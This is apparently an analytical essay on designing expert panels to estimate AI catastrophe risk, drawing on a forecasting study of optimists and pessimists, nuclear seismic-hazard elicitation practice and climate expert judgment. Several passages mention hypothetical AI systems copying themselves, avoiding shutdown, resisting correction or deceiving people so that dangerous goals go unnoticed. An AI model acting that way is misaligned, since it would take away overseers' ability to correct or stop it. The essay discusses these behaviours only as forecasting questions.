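The 20% and 0.12% in the study's abstract are the final medians. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and almost all of the movement came from the pessimists. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. The debate may have had little to do with this, since three of the six cited the response of governments or the public to AI risk, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react. Among the optimists, five raised their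 estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

Participants in this kind of exercise fairly often change their views little or not at all. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to put in either group. Some of the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory held.

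A simple failure to listen is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two camps in the AI study. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant for the three best arguments on each side, and each camp's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written themselves. The optimists argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100 and that killing everyone is very hard. The pessimists argued that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment, and that competition pushes companies to be careless. Some misunderstanding may have remained, since people can summarise an argument without fully appreciating its force.

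### Which questions explained the gap

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of catastrophe. The researchers chose 33, almost all of which would be settled by 2030, and asked for forecasts that took about ten minutes each. Four questions received about an hour's work each. Participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it was yes. The researchers used these to work out each person's estimate if the answer was no. They could then calculate how far apart the optimist and pessimist in each of the 121 possible pairs would be once they knew the answer.

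The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The calculation for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how this would work. Blake, an optimist, starts at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap widens to about 30.3 points. If the answer is no, Yael drops to 19.4% while Blake barely moves, and the gap narrows to 19.2. Their forecasts combine to about a 22% chance of yes, so the gap they should expect is

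0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The best crux reduces disagreement by 5.35% on the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, leaving a gap of about 21.5 points. Most of the reduction comes from pessimists, who would worry less if the dangerous abilities failed to appear. The median optimist would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the abilities did appear, but gave that only a 1% chance.

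This question, asked in a quick and an in-depth version, was the most useful for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best, whether AI would autonomously create and deploy new AI software, was the most useful for only seven. No question about events before 2030 explained more than about 5–10% of the gap between the camps. The researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so a combination of events could explain more.

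Six questions made no difference to the median member of either camp. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030, and another was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Both are common topics in public debate. Some of the other questions may have failed because of their wording. For instance, both camps thought it mattered whether capable AI systems tend to seek power and resources, but a question about published demonstrations of this tendency did not move either median.

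A few questions would probably push the camps further apart. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median pessimist's estimate would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine optimists who answered would not change theirs. Both sides thought the researchers were unlikely to do this, so the pessimists would probably become slightly more worried while the optimists stayed where they were, and the expected disagreement for the typical pair rose by about 10%. Each camp mainly trusted people like its own members, and the optimists cared more about whether superforecasters would change their minds.

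From this result, but not from an average, a government can learn that one programme of tests is worth watching for both camps and that an announcement by prominent alignment researchers would convince only one of them. Equal seats also revealed differences within the smaller camp. Some pessimists considered a positive finding by METR alarming because it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others found it reassuring because testers would have caught the danger in time. A panel with two pessimists could easily have included only one of these views.

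### What the camps agreed on

Both camps expected powerful AI this century. The median optimist gave a 90% chance, and the median pessimist 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also agreed more closely about bad outcomes when the researchers looked beyond 2100 and beyond extinction. A longer survey covered extinction, a halving of the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, with AI as the cause in each case. These are the median probabilities that at least one of them would happen first in a given period:

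| Period | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within a thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The last row implies a 30% chance of disaster for the optimists and 40% for the pessimists, a far smaller gap than 0.12% against 20%. Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median pessimist expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median optimist by 2450. The optimists thought robots would lag behind software, society would adopt new systems slowly, and some important tasks would still need people.

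Timing and the strict definition of catastrophe explain only part of the gap between the camps. When the researchers asked about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% among optimists and 32% among pessimists. The optimists started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the pessimists pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The pessimists were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the optimists wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in practice.

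It is hard to know whether these differences come from the members' views on AI or from their professions. All eleven pessimists were domain experts, while nine of the eleven optimists were superforecasters, whose track records come from questions that mostly resolve within a year or two. Good forecasters may typically be reluctant to trust long theoretical arguments, whatever they think of AI. Only two optimists were domain experts, which is too few to separate the effect of profession from that of views on AI.

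An organiser who repeated the study could recruit AI researchers as some of the optimists. There should be plenty, since a quarter of AI Impacts' December 2024 respondents answered 1% or less. If five or six of the eleven optimists were AI researchers and the rest were superforecasters, the organiser could check whether both groups reacted to the same evidence. The pessimists would ideally be mixed in a similar way, though pessimistic superforecasters may be harder to find.

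The institute also treated the two camps differently, even though they had equal seats. It gave the optimists extra reading that set out the case for concern, and arranged three question-and-answer sessions for them with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. This was a reasonable response to critics who said that the forecasters in the earlier tournament had never properly heard that case, and it makes the optimists' refusal to change their views more striking. But the pessimists had no matching programme and did less than half as many hours of work, so the study is a weaker test of whether the optimists' best arguments could have persuaded them.

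### How many camps to recognise

Critics object that the result of a balanced panel depends on how many camps the organiser recognises. In the invented field, with five seats per camp, splitting the optimists into two camps lowered the average from 10.5% to 7.3%. If the organiser instead splits the pessimists into those who fear misuse of AI and those who fear losing control of it, the pessimists get ten seats to the optimists' five, and the average rises to 13.7%. Both divisions are sensible, so an organiser could defend whichever one gives the answer they prefer.

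Splitting the optimists into enough camps turns a balanced panel into a proportional one. If the organiser divides the eighty optimists into four groups of twenty, the twenty pessimists become one of five equal camps. Giving each camp two seats then produces a panel of eight optimists and two pessimists.

One reply is to define the camps by their answers to the study's main question and to publish the boundaries before recruiting anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds of 1% and 10% are an example. Everyone who answers 1% is then in the same camp, whatever their reasons, and no group can gain seats by presenting itself as a new school of thought. The organizers still have to choose the thresholds, but that choice is public.

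This reply doesn't fit the purpose of the panel well. Someone who wants to know why experts disagree needs to hear their different reasons, and these do not always follow the camps. In the institute's study, 22 participants considered whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would be a sign of greater risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. Among the pessimists, five said greater and six said lower. Among the optimists, five said greater, two said lower and four said it made no difference. An organiser who sorted the same people by their view of rapid growth would have had quite different camps.

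A better solution is to fix the number of seats for each side and then divide them among that side's main arguments. Of five seats for optimists, for example, two could go to people who trust current safety methods, two to people who think dangerous AI is a long way off, and one to someone who makes a different argument. If the organiser later discovers a third kind of optimist, that person takes one of the five seats and the pessimists lose none of theirs. This works as long as neither side has more important arguments than seats. The organiser still has to judge which arguments are important, but a poor judgement affects which arguments the panel hears without changing the ratio between the sides.

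### The missing middle

Dividing a field in two also excludes people who belong to neither side. The institute sought optimists with estimates below 1% and pessimists whose estimates it expected to be above 10%. A researcher who answered 5%, the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, would have fit neither camp, although that survey asked a broader question. By December 2024, half of the survey's respondents gave answers between 1% and 25%.

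Dividing participants into two camps can hide a lot, as the institute's own figures show. At the start, the most worried optimist gave 3%, while the pessimists ranged from 4% to 65%. Some participants did not think the labels fit them. One optimist put "risk-concerned" in quotation marks because they considered themselves concerned too. Another wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A third saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity. These optimists may be closer to the pessimists on what to do about AI than their estimates suggest.

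Experts with intermediate views may also have arguments of their own. An expert who puts the risk at 5% may have found a way to combine both camps' cases, for instance by accepting that alignment is hard but expecting early accidents to make governments act. A panel of committed optimists and pessimists might never hear that position from someone who holds it.

Defenders of two-camp panels can answer that people at opposite ends are more likely to disagree about the premises that matter, so comparing them shows more clearly what those premises are. The Wikipedia study also gives some reason to expect a more substantial debate among opponents than among moderates. This is a fair defence of using the extremes to find the causes of disagreement. But the distance between the two camps does not measure how divided the field is, because the organiser created part of that distance by leaving out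 the people in between.

Organisers can also add a third group. With 22 places, they could seat seven people with estimates below 1%, eight from 1% to 10% and seven above 10%. People in the middle could then give their own views, but the number of pairs from opposite ends would fall from 121 to 49, so organisers would have far fewer comparisons to show which questions divide the two ends.

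## Seismic hazard practice: covering the range of technically defensible interpretations

On both proportional and balanced panels, a camp's influence depends on its number of seats. Engineers who estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear sites separate influence from seats. They invite some experts to argue for particular earthquake models, and ask others to decide which models the evidence supports and how much weight to give each. The arrangement grew out of a dispute over two studies of the same American power plants in the 1980s.

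### One expert in five

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed each level of severity. One of its two main inputs describes where earthquakes can start, how large they can be and how often they happen. The other, the ground-motion model, estimates the shaking that an earthquake of a given size causes at a given distance. Most of the seismic risk to a nuclear plant usually comes from shaking that has a yearly chance of between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Instrument records are far too short to measure such frequencies, so analysts rely on experts to extrapolate from the records.

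In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each ran such a study for the central and eastern United States. *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) manual, describes how their methods differed. Livermore sent its experts questionnaires, held no workshops and did not encourage them to discuss their answers with one another. The institute gave all its experts the same database and formed them into teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. The teams met in workshops to review the data and the competing hypotheses. The institute's project staff handled ground motion themselves.

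Analysts found significant differences between the two studies' results for the 56 sites that both covered, though there had been little sign at the time that these choices would matter much. One important cause was that the experts' answers left two numbers in the standard formula for earthquake frequency uncorrelated, when they should move together. The first number sets the overall rate of earthquakes, and the second sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

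One of the five members of the Livermore ground-motion panel gave values well outside the range of the other four, which moved the mean significantly. In an invented example, four experts put the yearly chance of a dangerous level of shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 21 in 100,000, and 96% of it comes from the fifth expert.

Livermore largely resolved the outlier problem in a 1993 follow-up, which used a composite ground-motion model. The follow-up's mean hazard estimate was still higher than the institute's in the range that matters most for plant safety, so the outlier had been only part of the problem. By then the commission, the US Department of Energy and the institute had set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members began work that year.

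Some sponsors wanted the committee to settle the differences between the two studies, but it decided that recommending a better method would be more useful. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) gives the committee's main conclusion, which is that the results of hazard studies differ because of their procedures, not because of technical matters. If the same is true of AI, two competent panels could publish different risk figures simply because one let its members talk to each other.

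### What the 1997 guidance asked of experts

The committee wanted every study to represent the views that the larger "informed technical community" would have if it carried out the study itself. An expert counted as informed if they had full access to the study's database and had taken part in all its discussions. Most of the community never goes through this process, so the views in question are hypothetical and a survey could not measure them.

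The committee described these views as a distribution with a center (the best estimate), a body (the shape of the bulk of the distribution around that estimate) and a range (the tails and the most extreme credible values).

Each expert had to interpret the data themselves and consider what the wider community would conclude from the same evidence. On an AI panel, a pessimist whose own estimate is 20% might have to submit a distribution with most of its weight near 1%, if they thought most of their colleagues would stay near 1% after a full briefing. An optimist with the same evidence and the same view of the field should submit something similar. The NRC concludes that any suitable group of experts should, in theory, produce the same result.

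This was the committee's answer to a worry about panels of advocates. If every member defends a personal view, organisers need to know how many advocates it takes to cover the whole community and how to combine their views to represent it. The number of seats per view matters much less when the experts all try to describe the same distribution.

In the most elaborate kind of study, a "technical facilitator/integrator" runs the discussions and combines the experts' distributions. The guidance encourages equal weights, provided that all the experts have the same data and act as evaluators, who weigh all the models, including other people's. The NRC would allow the facilitator to give an expert less weight than the others, or none, only when the expert clearly refuses to act as an objective evaluator and attempts to solve the problem during the study have failed. It also concedes that experts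 may feel less responsible for a result if the facilitator can remove them from it.

The committee used "outlier expert" to mean someone whose interpretation differs significantly from the rest of the panel's and is not well supported by logic or data. An expert who is far from the others but has a good case is not an outlier in this sense. The NRC also warns against excluding an interpretation because one dislikes its results.

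### Why a lone view might count for a hundredth

The 1997 guidance also introduced the advice that an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, because even one seat on a small panel can exaggerate how common a very rare view is.

Suppose a panel has *n* equally weighted members, and only one of them supports a certain model. That member's weight is 1/*n*. The organiser then enlarges the panel by adding a like-minded colleague for each of the other *n* − 1 members, but nobody else in the field supports the lone proponent's model. The panel now has 2*n* − 1 members, and the proponent's weight has fallen to 1/(2*n* − 1). If the panel grows from five members to nine, the weight drops from 20% to 11%, although the evidence for the model has not changed.

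If the organiser keeps going until the panel includes a whole community of 100, the weight falls to 1/100. The invented earthquake panel shows the effect on the mean:

| Members | Weight of the lone expert | Mean yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/5 | 21 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 12 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 2 in 100,000 |

The answer in the first row depends mostly on whether the organiser happened to invite that one person. The organiser can get the result in the last row without questioning 95 more people by giving that person a weight of 1/100 on the panel of five.

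The correction applies only to a view that is that rare in the whole field. In the invented AI field, where a fifth of the experts are pessimists, a single pessimist on a panel of five already has proportional weight. An organiser who enlarged that panel would soon find a second pessimist. Cutting the first one's weight to 1/9 or 1/100 because they were the only pessimist on the panel would misrepresent the field.

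The argument also doesn't depend on whether the lone expert is right. Someone who has just discovered a fault may be the only one who accepts it for a year, and a head count during that time would give their view a weight of 1/100. If the discovery would persuade most colleagues once they had studied it, then most of the committee's hypothetical *informed* community already holds the new view, and it deserves far more than 1/100. But the experts on the panel have to guess how persuasive the discovery would be.

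### From the community's views to defensible interpretations

In 2012 the NRC changed the stated goal of studies to representing the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The NRC explains that people had often ignored the word "informed" in the earlier goal, or had taken it to mean "expert in the field", so some thought that a study was supposed to poll the community for its opinions. It also replaced the term "community distribution" with "integrated distribution", so that nobody would think the final models came from a poll.

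The NRC presents this as a clarification of what the committee had always intended, and it insists that studies must still examine the wider community's views carefully. The commission wants judgments, which require reasoning from evidence to a claim, rather than the opinions a poll would collect. On this account, it makes no sense to ask how many experts are needed to represent the field, because they all have the task of assessing the same thing.

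The new wording can matter, however, to someone with a rare view. Under the old goal, the view's weight depended on how many informed colleagues would share it. Now it depends on whether the view survives technical challenge and how strong the case for it is, so an interpretation with one supporter could get a weight of 30%, and one with forty supporters could be dropped from the study.

The number of experts who support a view still matters somewhat. According to the NRC, one reason for contacting outside researchers in the second-simplest of the four levels of study is to find out how much support the competing hypotheses have. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which adapts the seismic procedure for other technical fields, also keeps the older goal of representing the center, body and range of the technical community's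 views. An organiser of an AI panel who wants to follow "the SSHAC method" therefore has to choose between that goal and covering the range of technically defensible interpretations. The choice matters most when a small group has a strong argument.

### Proponents argue and evaluators decide

The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) is the current manual for earthquake studies. The four levels of study range from a small team working mainly from existing material to large projects with workshops. At Level 3, the team of evaluators builds a single model together. At Level 4, individual evaluators or small teams each build their own, and a facilitator combines them. The commission regards these two levels as equally reassuring to a regulator. In a Level 3 study, these are the main roles:

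| Role | Task | Sets weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data impartially, including its limits | No |
| Proponent | Argues for a particular model and defends it | No |
| Evaluator | Questions the others, builds the final model and justifies it | Yes |
| Peer reviewer | Checks that the team considered everything relevant and gave adequate reasons | No |

The evaluators begin by collecting the data, models and methods that might matter. At a first workshop, they and the resource experts identify the important issues and the evidence on them. At a second, proponents of rival models defend them against questions from the evaluators and criticism from one another. The evaluators then build a preliminary model, which the peer reviewers challenge at a third workshop. The team revises the model before the analysts calculate the final hazard.

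The model is usually a logic tree. It branches wherever the evidence allows several interpretations, and the evaluators give each branch a weight. They may adopt a proponent's model, adjust it or develop a new one. The NRC requires written reasons for the weights and for leaving out any model that exists in the technical community.

Evaluators must remove interpretations they do not consider credible, rather than keep them in the tree with a tiny weight so that everyone feels included. The NRC argues that such token weights corrupt the evaluation, complicate the calculations and can have unforeseen effects on the result. In the last row of the earlier table, for example, giving a 1% weight to the view that shaking has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 doubles the mean, even if that view has no merit.

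The opposite mistake is to make the distribution too narrow. Experts tend to underestimate their own uncertainty, and published models may not cover all the possibilities. Evaluators therefore have to reject bad interpretations and also look for reasonable ones that nobody has proposed yet. A panel that only invites people with published estimates has no way of finding these.

The roles depend on what a person is doing, and one expert can play several. In a 1990s seismic study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository, the organisers handed out hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent" to keep the roles clear. An evaluator who has developed a model can argue for it in a workshop, as long as everyone knows about the change of role and the evaluator returns to being impartial afterwards. According to the NRC, such evaluators have been willing to point out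 weaknesses in their own models, and some have even suggested leaving those models out of the study.

Experts do not become impartial without being told to. In a 2004 ground-motion study by the Electric Power Research Institute, a single integrator was responsible for the result and used a panel of experts as a sounding board. The NRC reports that the experts remained proponents because nobody had put them on the evaluation team or made them responsible for the final model. Later studies used larger teams whose members all share responsibility. By the end, each evaluator has to be able to defend the whole distribution, including the branches they like least. The team's leader has to remove any member who is repeatedly partial and will not change.

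The guidelines are also meant to stop evaluators from working backwards from the answer. An evaluator who knows that a site's hazard is just below a safety limit may hesitate to accept a model that would push it over. The NRC therefore recommends that analysts present early results only in relative form, for example by dividing every level of shaking by the value in a reference case. Evaluators can then see which issues matter most without learning the actual hazard.

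The peer reviewers follow the study from beginning to end, so they can point out missing evidence or a weak justification while there is still time to correct it. They judge whether the team has given adequate technical reasons, even if they would have chosen different weights themselves. At the end, they write a letter stating whether the study followed the procedure and justified its conclusions. Each reviewer serves as an individual and may not represent an employer.

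### No test for a complete range

The NRC states that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the center, body and range, and that if such a test existed, nobody would need the study. Confidence has to come from the procedure and the peer reviewers' approval.

The procedure can establish only that the team considered the known alternatives and explained what it did with them. A team can consult every relevant paper, question every proponent and document every decision, and still miss the mechanism that causes the next disaster. Peer reviewers from the same profession may miss it for the same reasons.

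Organisers can at least check whether a second study gives a similar answer. The best example is Yucca Mountain, where two expert panels estimated the chance that volcanic activity would disrupt the repository. The first had ten members and reported in 1996. The second had eight and reported in 2008, after researchers had drilled new boreholes and improved their methods. The NRC reports that the center, body and range of the two results were very similar. But six members of the second panel had also been on the first, so the results may have agreed partly because those members remembered the earlier study. The similarity also doesn't show that either estimate was accurate.

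An NRC-sponsored trial of the method, published in 2002, offers some evidence that discussion can remove unnecessary disagreement. Experts assessing earthquake sources for two nuclear sites in the south-eastern United States started with fairly different maps of the zones where earthquakes could begin, and ended with one map that incorporated all their opinions. According to the NRC, some of the differences had been artificial, and the experts kept only the real ones. The AI optimists and pessimists who debated in 2023 did not have similar success.

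### The Swiss dispute

The sharpest criticism came from Switzerland, where the PEGASOS project estimated earthquake hazard at four nuclear power plants. The project finished in 2004 and was the first SSHAC study of the most elaborate kind outside the United States. Four teams of three experts assessed the sources of earthquakes, five experts assessed ground motion, and another four assessed how the soil and rock beneath the plants would respond. The mean hazard estimate was higher than in studies from about fifteen years earlier.

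The Swiss nuclear regulator accepted the results, but the power companies that had paid for the project were unhappy. Klügel argued in 2005 that the method leads to an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". For example, if evaluators put 90% of the weight on a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and 10% on a chance of 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 11 in 100,000. A few cautious additions like this, each with a modest weight, could produce a high mean that hardly any of the experts consider likely.

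According to the NRC, the organisation that managed the project re-examined the earlier studies and found that most of the increase came from mistakes in them, including incorrect treatment of the natural variability of ground motion and an error in one calculation. Musson and colleagues also answered Klügel in 2005, and the NRC considers his conclusion refuted. However, the NRC recommends the SSHAC method, so it is not a neutral judge of the dispute.

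The first reply explains well why the Swiss figures rose, but it does not rule out that another study could accumulate too much uncertainty. The ban on token weights partly guards against this, because it stops evaluators from widening the distribution just to look thorough. Much still depends on whether evaluators are willing to reject weak models and whether reviewers notice when they are not.

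The NRC does criticise parts of the project. It thinks the experts on soil and rock had an unreasonable task, because they had to estimate properties of the ground that engineers could have measured. Organisers should use expert judgment only for the uncertainty that remains after reasonable data collection. The sponsors also knew little about how the project was applying the method while it was under way. The companies did not follow progress through the peer reviewers, because the regulator had hired the reviewers and they reported to it rather than to the project's management. The NRC now advises sponsors to attend the workshops as observers. The companies later used the SSHAC method again in a follow-up project to refine the results with new site measurements.

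### What an AI panel could borrow

The method has mostly been used for earthquakes and volcanoes. In 2018 the NRC thought the method could apply to other natural hazards, such as tsunamis, but that there was too little experience to write detailed instructions for them. The 2024 guidance draws on three pilot projects in which experts estimated inputs for other kinds of risk analysis. Applying the method to AI catastrophe would be a much larger step, because there is no agreed model of how such a catastrophe would happen.

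An AI panel could still adopt the division of roles. Well-known optimists and pessimists would appear as proponents, and staff of AI companies could present unpublished test results as resource experts. None of them would set weights, so an organiser could invite eight optimists and two pessimists, or five of each, without directly changing the result. Each side would need enough people to present its main arguments well, and the evaluators could call more people if they had not understood a point.

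Finding evaluators would be harder. The NRC wants people with a strong technical background who can assess evidence objectively and set aside their own models. It also wants a team with varied perspectives that no single organisation dominates. For AI, such a team might include a machine-learning researcher, a specialist in AI safety, an engineer who has analysed accidents in another industry and an experienced forecaster. They could have opinions of their own, since people without them may not exist in this field, but they would need to be able to explain the strongest case for a figure they do not believe.

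Each camp might still suspect the evaluators of favouring the other, since both sides in the 2023 debate mainly trusted people like themselves. Choosing evaluators could therefore revive the dispute about seats, with five or six powerful seats at stake instead of ten ordinary ones. The SSHAC answer is that impartial evaluators should reach much the same result whoever they are. Organisers could test this by having two teams hear the same proponents, one team weighted towards people who had privately given low estimates and the other towards people who had given high ones. If the teams produced similar distributions, critics would have less reason to complain about the selection. Widely different distributions would show that the evaluators' earlier opinions still had a strong influence.

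The evaluators would then have to decide whether 0.1% and 20% are both defensible. In the seismic procedure, they would not judge these totals directly. They would look at the interpretations that lead to them, one step at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone accepts a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. The camps disagree about the chance that such a system would pursue dangerous goals, which could be 5% or 50%, and about the chance that people would then fail to stop it before a catastrophe, which could be 2% or 45%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives four possible totals:

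| Chance of dangerous goals | Failure to stop it: 2% | Failure to stop it: 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 20% |

The camps' usual estimates are in opposite corners. The other two combinations are just as possible, though neither camp may have anyone to argue for them. If the evaluators find all the readings defensible and weight the two at each step equally, the mean estimate is 5.8%.

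That figure assumes that the two disagreements are independent, but they may not be. If AI systems turn out to be very good at deceiving people, dangerous goals might be both harder to remove in training and harder to notice in time. If the two high readings always occur together, and the two low ones do too, only those two combinations remain and the mean rises to 10.2%. The earthquake studies of the 1980s had the same difficulty with their two linked numbers. Evaluators on an AI panel would have to ask the proponents how their answers to different questions are connected, because final estimates alone don't show this.

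Excluding a reading can matter even more than the weights. If the evaluators conclude that a 50% chance of dangerous goals is indefensible, the highest total in the table falls from 20% to 2%. If they reject the 2% chance of failing to stop such a system, the lowest total rises from 0.09% to 2%. One such exclusion could remove an entire camp's position from the result, so the evaluators would have to publish their reasons in enough detail for that camp to answer them.

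Evaluators of earthquake models can often compare them with recordings of real earthquakes. For AI, tests of current systems can settle some questions, and the lesson from Switzerland is to run those tests before asking anyone for an opinion. Other questions concern future systems that nobody can test yet. On those, whether an evaluator finds the pessimists' higher risk estimates defensible will depend on whether the evaluator accepts a plausible mechanism as evidence or shares the optimists' preference for observed behaviour.

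The evaluators would therefore need to agree on and publish a standard of evidence before hearing the proponents. Peer reviewers from both camps could say at that stage whether they accepted it. They might well refuse, since much of the camps' disagreement is about the standard of evidence. In that case, the evaluators would have no agreed ground for excluding either side's interpretations, and the distribution would have to run from about 0.1% to 20%.

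Time is another obstacle. The second volcanic study at Yucca Mountain took more than three years, and an AI panel's evidence could be out of date long before then. Smaller studies can be faster. In the late 1990s, panels of four or five experts each took about a year to assess particular questions about the repository, such as how quickly its waste containers would corrode. The NRC also allows analysts to revise one part of an existing model when new information affects only that part. If a new test changed what researchers knew about dangerous goals, an AI panel could reconsider that step without revising the rest of the tree.

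## The case for reporting the camps separately

Proportional panels, balanced panels and seismic studies can all end with a single figure for the risk. Some analysts would instead keep the camps' answers separate. The best-known argument for this comes from climate research, in a short essay by David Keith.

### Keith's argument against combining

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, starts from the premise that the share of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that the view is correct. An organiser who questions another thousand people learns more precisely how common pessimism is, but not how likely the pessimists are to be right. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a public review draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, draws on Keith's essay. It distinguishes choosing experts from drawing a random sample to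 estimate a true value, since one outlier on a panel may be right and everyone else wrong.

Averaging is easier to defend when experts share a model and differ only over the value of a quantity in it. Suppose two engineers agree on how a reactor could fail, but one thinks a certain valve sticks 2% of the time and the other thinks 4%. An analyst can use 3%, because both engineers are estimating the same quantity.

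Keith objects to averaging rival models. Imagine that the optimists in the invented field see AI as a tool that does harm through accidents, and the pessimists see it as an agent that may resist correction. A new law would make companies test for accidents. On the optimists' model, the law halves the risk from 1% to 0.5%. On the pessimists' model, the risk stays at 20%. The proportional panel's average falls from 4.8% to 4.4%, a reduction of about 8%. Nobody in the field expects a reduction of that size, because everyone thinks the law will either halve the risk or leave it unchanged.

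A statistician could reply that the average is still the right number to act on. If *w* is the probability that the pessimists' model is correct, and the optimists' model is the only alternative, the overall risk is

*w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 1%.

Seismic evaluators do much the same when they weight the branches of a logic tree. The formula works only if *w* is the probability that a model is correct, but a simple average of a panel's answers sets *w* to the pessimists' share of the seats.

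Keith therefore treats difficulty in combining opinions as a "warning flag". If plausible pooling rules give materially different answers, the analyst should usually keep the opinions separate and change the kind of analysis rather than look for a better rule. The rules differ this much in the invented field, where the proportional panel's median is 1% and its mean is 4.8%.

Keith prefers less all-encompassing forms of policy analysis, which he expects to give more robust results. For AI, an analyst could test each proposed policy against each camp's estimate. Say that a catastrophe would cost society 1,000 units and that each of three possible rules would halve its probability. A rule is then worth having if its cost is less than 500 units multiplied by the probability of catastrophe:

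| Cost of the rule | Worth it if the risk is above | Optimists (1%) | Pessimists (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.6% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 30 units | 6% | Reject | Adopt |
| 150 units | 30% | Reject | Reject |

The camps disagree about the risk by a factor of twenty, yet they give the same advice on the cheapest rule and the most expensive one. Only the decision on the 30-unit rule depends on which camp is right. It is also the only decision that depends on the choice of panel, because the proportional panel, at 4.8%, would reject the rule and the balanced panel, at 10.5%, would adopt it. CCSP likewise observes that some deep disagreements between experts make little difference to policy, while others are critical.

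### Who needs a single number

Keith complained that analysts of climate policy too often wrote as if for a benevolent world dictator, who would add up all the costs and benefits and then choose. Such a dictator would need a combined estimate to do that calculation. Keith thought this picture was unrealistic and led analysts to neglect important features of the problem, such as how much it varies.

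Most readers of a study on AI risk are not in the dictator's position either. Members of a legislature already trust different experts, and to bargain with their opponents they need to know what their opponents' experts believe. Governments negotiating a treaty have a similar need. A research funder wants to know which experiment might settle the dispute, but an average hides it. But a regulator who has to compare the risk with a numerical limit does need a single figure, as does an insurer setting a premium.

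### What climate researchers learned by keeping answers apart

Keith had experience with this approach. In 1995 he and Morgan published *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, which CCSP cites as an example of eliciting judgments from climate scientists individually. For such studies, CCSP recommends choosing people from all the relevant disciplines and schools of thought. The organisers usually publish the experts' names without saying who gave which answer, so that nobody has to worry about how colleagues will react to an extreme estimate.

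Morgan and Keith asked experts for a probability distribution for each quantity, and also how their own estimates might change after further research. A pessimist on AI could answer that their 20% estimate would probably be somewhere between 10% and 35% after five more years of safety tests. An optimist could expect to stay at 1% whatever the tests found. Both answers would give the organiser useful information that no average of the two current estimates contains.

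Other climate studies show what a combined result can conceal. CCSP describes a 1994 elicitation on climate damage by the economist William Nordhaus, which revealed a systematic divide between social and natural scientists. CCSP also compared individual experts' judgments about aerosols, fine particles in the atmosphere, with the summary range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The comparison suggested that the IPCC had been overconfident.

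Experts who answer separately can still agree. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face about three future scenarios. All 14 named the effect of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future warming. A government can use a finding like that to decide where to spend research money, and the researchers did not have to pool any probabilities to get it.

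Keith also co-authored the 2010 study, so these examples come from a small circle of researchers. But the idea has support outside that circle, in a study of river restoration. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* found slight to considerable differences between experts' judgments. It treats such differences as a possible sign of distinct schools of thought, and suggests analysing separately how each judgment affects the assessment.

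### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have set up two large expert bodies on AI, and neither pools its members' probabilities of catastrophe in its main summary. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

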